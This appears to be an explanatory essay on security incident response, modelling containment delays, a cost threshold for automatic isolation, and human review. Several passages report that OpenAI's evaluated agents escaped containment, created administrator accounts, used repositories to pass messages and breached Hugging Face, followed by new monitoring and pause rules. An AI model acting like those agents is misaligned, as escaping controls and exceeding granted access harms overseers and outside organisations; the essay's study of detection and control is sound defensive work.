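The delay between an intruder's action and the defender's response has six parts. The times below are invented, though the first two are typical for cloud logs.

| Stage | What happens | Team (minutes) | Mostly automated (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Telemetry reaches the SIEM | 5 | 5 |
| Scoring | A detector raises an alarm | 5 | 5 |
| Triage | An analyst or a model finds the alarm serious | 20 | 3 |
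| Paging | The alarm reaches someone who can act | 10 | 0 |
| Decision | That person decides to isolate the machine | 15 | 0 |
| Containment | The machine loses its connections | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | 60 | 14 |

Suppose an intruder gets in at 09:00, leaves a detectable trace at once, and needs 30 minutes to get from one machine to the next. The intruder reaches a second machine at 09:30, just as the analyst finishes triage. If the intruder then spreads from both machines, they hold four by 10:00, when the team isolates the first. The automated response would isolate the first machine at 09:14, before the intruder reaches a second.

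Automating one part may not be enough. If a model does the triage and people do the rest, the response takes 43 minutes. If people do the triage and software does the rest, it takes 31 minutes, which is still slightly too late.

Even the 14-minute response would come too late to prevent a theft that begins after four minutes, because collection and scoring alone take ten. EDR can avoid most of that delay by analyzing and blocking activity on the machine itself. If the intruder is using a stolen cloud account from elsewhere, there may be no company machine to isolate. In that case, strict limits on what the account can do help more than a fast alarm, because they apply from the first API call.

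### When to isolate a machine automatically

Let p be the probability that a machine is compromised, C the cost of isolating a harmless machine, and L the loss from leaving a compromised one connected. Isolating the machine has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pL. Isolation is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (L + C)

If isolating a harmless machine costs $10,000 (C) and isolating a compromised one prevents a loss of $1,000,000 (L), isolation is worthwhile when the probability of compromise is above about 1%. At exactly 1%, a company would isolate 99 harmless machines for each compromised one, spending $990,000 to prevent a $1,000,000 loss.

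The threshold is much higher for a system that customers depend on, unless a breach there would also cost much more:

| System | C | L | Isolate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's computer | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | 1% |
| Payment server | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 33% |
| Payment server with very sensitive data | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | 9% |
| System whose shutdown costs more than a breach | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 67% |

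In the earlier correlation example, one weak signal raised the probability of a compromise to 0.2%. Two independent signals would raise it to almost 4%, and three raised it to 44%. By this rule, software should isolate the employee's computer after two signals and the payment server after three, provided the signals are independent.

A low threshold doesn't justify isolating a machine for every suspicious event. CrowdStrike's threat hunters start from 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, or one for every 140,000 leads. Even if each message were based on a hundred leads, fewer than one lead in a thousand would have contributed to a message.

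The formula also makes several assumptions that can fail:

- Isolation prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, because the intruder has already copied a password, the threshold for the employee's computer doubles to about 2%.
- Isolating a compromised machine costs nothing. A payment server's customers lose service whether or not there is an intruder, and if that costs $500,000 either way, the threshold rises from 33% to 50%.
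- Mistakes are independent. One bad rule could isolate a thousand computers at once, which may cost far more than a thousand separate mistakes because the company can no longer work around them.
- The probability is accurate. Language models often express near-certainty in wrong verdicts, so a team would need to check their scores against past cases first.

The formula also leaves out the option of asking someone to check first. Suppose the check takes half an hour and always gives the right answer, but an intruder does 20% of the damage in the meantime. Immediate isolation is then better only when

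p > C / (0.2L + C)

This gives thresholds of about 5% for the employee's computer and 71% for the ordinary payment server. At a probability of 44%, software should isolate the computer immediately, but a person should look at the server first.

### What automated containment has done

There is better evidence that automation saves time than that it acts correctly. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a system of AI agents at a large telecom operator, whose builders say it cut average detection and response times by 40% and reduced the human work to a twelfth of what it had been. A 40% cut would bring the hour in the example down to 36 minutes, still too slow for an attack that spreads in 30. Response time also doesn't measure how many harmless machines or accounts a system cuts off.

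The wrong actions that models often took in the OpenSec simulations suggest that this number could be high.

Automated security software caused large outages long before language models. In April 2010, after a faulty update, McAfee's antivirus software classified a core Windows file as a virus and quarantined it. Many computers running Windows XP lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. The incident shows how one error can spread to every customer that installs the same update, although the software misjudged a file rather than deciding to isolate a machine.

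Late containment also takes more work. On 20 July 2026, the day after the alarm that finally stopped its evaluation, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, shut down six of their containers and disable 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. It also began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, because isolating a single machine would have achieved little by then.

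### The new rules at OpenAI and Hugging Face

After the July attack, OpenAI set time limits for handling alarms from the monitors that read its own agents' reasoning. The target for notifying staff is 30 minutes. Anyone paged about a severe alarm can end the experiment, and teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building software that will stop an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

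The important change is that the new rule requires a pause when there is doubt. After the port sweep in June, OpenAI's on-call staff had let the run continue. The new rule makes sense because pausing a test usually wastes some computing time and delays the work, while letting it continue could harm another company.

But the rule might not have stopped the run in June. The alarm came from a security tool, not from a monitor of the agents' reasoning. And although the activity was real, the staff could have reached the same decision if a "false" alarm includes real activity with an acceptable explanation, such as a hacking test. OpenAI is separately developing rules on which behaviour and security signals require escalation, and on who can pause or isolate a system.

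The two limits add up to an hour, about twice the average breakout time. An hour would still have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where more than 11 hours passed between the first leaked secrets and the first command on a worker. On 19 July, a half-hour limit would have stopped the evaluation about five hours earlier.

A pause also has to last until someone finds the cause. In early July, OpenAI took its package server offline, repaired it and resumed the tests. The agents soon escaped again. Security practitioners quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) criticise OpenAI for not monitoring the server more closely after the first break-in. IANS recommends deciding in advance which behaviour counts as an incident, isolating the agent when it occurs, and investigating before restoring access.

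Hugging Face now pages staff within minutes, on any day of the week, when an alarm is rated severe enough. This can save far more time than a faster detection model. If a team works eight hours a day from Monday to Friday and nobody is on call, an alarm at a random moment waits about 15 hours on average, and one late on Friday afternoon can wait 64 hours.

Hugging Face also tightened its admission controls, which check a new container before it starts. Even without an alarm, such controls can block a container configured to access a machine's whole disk, as the intruders' container was. Hugging Face has not published which containers its tightened controls block.

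American agencies now recommend similar preparation. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA wants organisations to authorise responses in advance. In the worked example, that could remove most of the 15 minutes spent on the decision. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October three agencies had published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents.

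### Should a person decide?

Keeping a person in the decision matters most when the software lacks context or a mistake would do serious damage. A person can call the engineer who is moving a payment server and learn that the strange logins are part of the work. Software may not know this, and it can repeat the same mistake on every server within seconds.

An intruder who knows which signs trigger automatic isolation could also fake them on healthy machines, causing the company's own software to disconnect those machines. A person reviewing the alarms might notice that the same suspicious file had suddenly appeared on twenty servers, and suspect a trick.

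In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the breach of 3CX, a maker of business phone software, to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence. Vuksan is mainly concerned with AI agents that close alarms. This concern supports treating closing an alarm differently from isolating a machine, because the machine's owner will complain about a wrongful isolation, while a wrongly closed alarm may never come up again.

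Supporters of automation reply that a person often can't act in time. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that defenders need AI that can respond at machine speed without waiting for approval. Many companies seem to be moving that way. A sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive, *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), reports a survey in which 91% of security practitioners planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027.

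Human review may also add less protection than expected. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, reports that analysts who had been told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without its advice. If that result holds in practice, someone who reads the model's verdict before the evidence is a weak check on the model. The calculation above assumed that the person is always right. If they miss one real attack in six, software should isolate the payment server without asking at a 60% probability of attack, rather than 71%.

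The argument for letting software isolate machines without human approval is convincing for employees' computers and test agents, where a wrongful isolation does little harm and someone can reverse it within minutes. It is much weaker for systems that customers depend on. For those, software can still revoke one credential or block connections to unfamiliar addresses while it pages someone. People can also decide beforehand which systems software may never isolate and how many machines it may isolate in an hour. If that limit is ten, a faulty rule would cut off ten computers before someone had to approve the next one.
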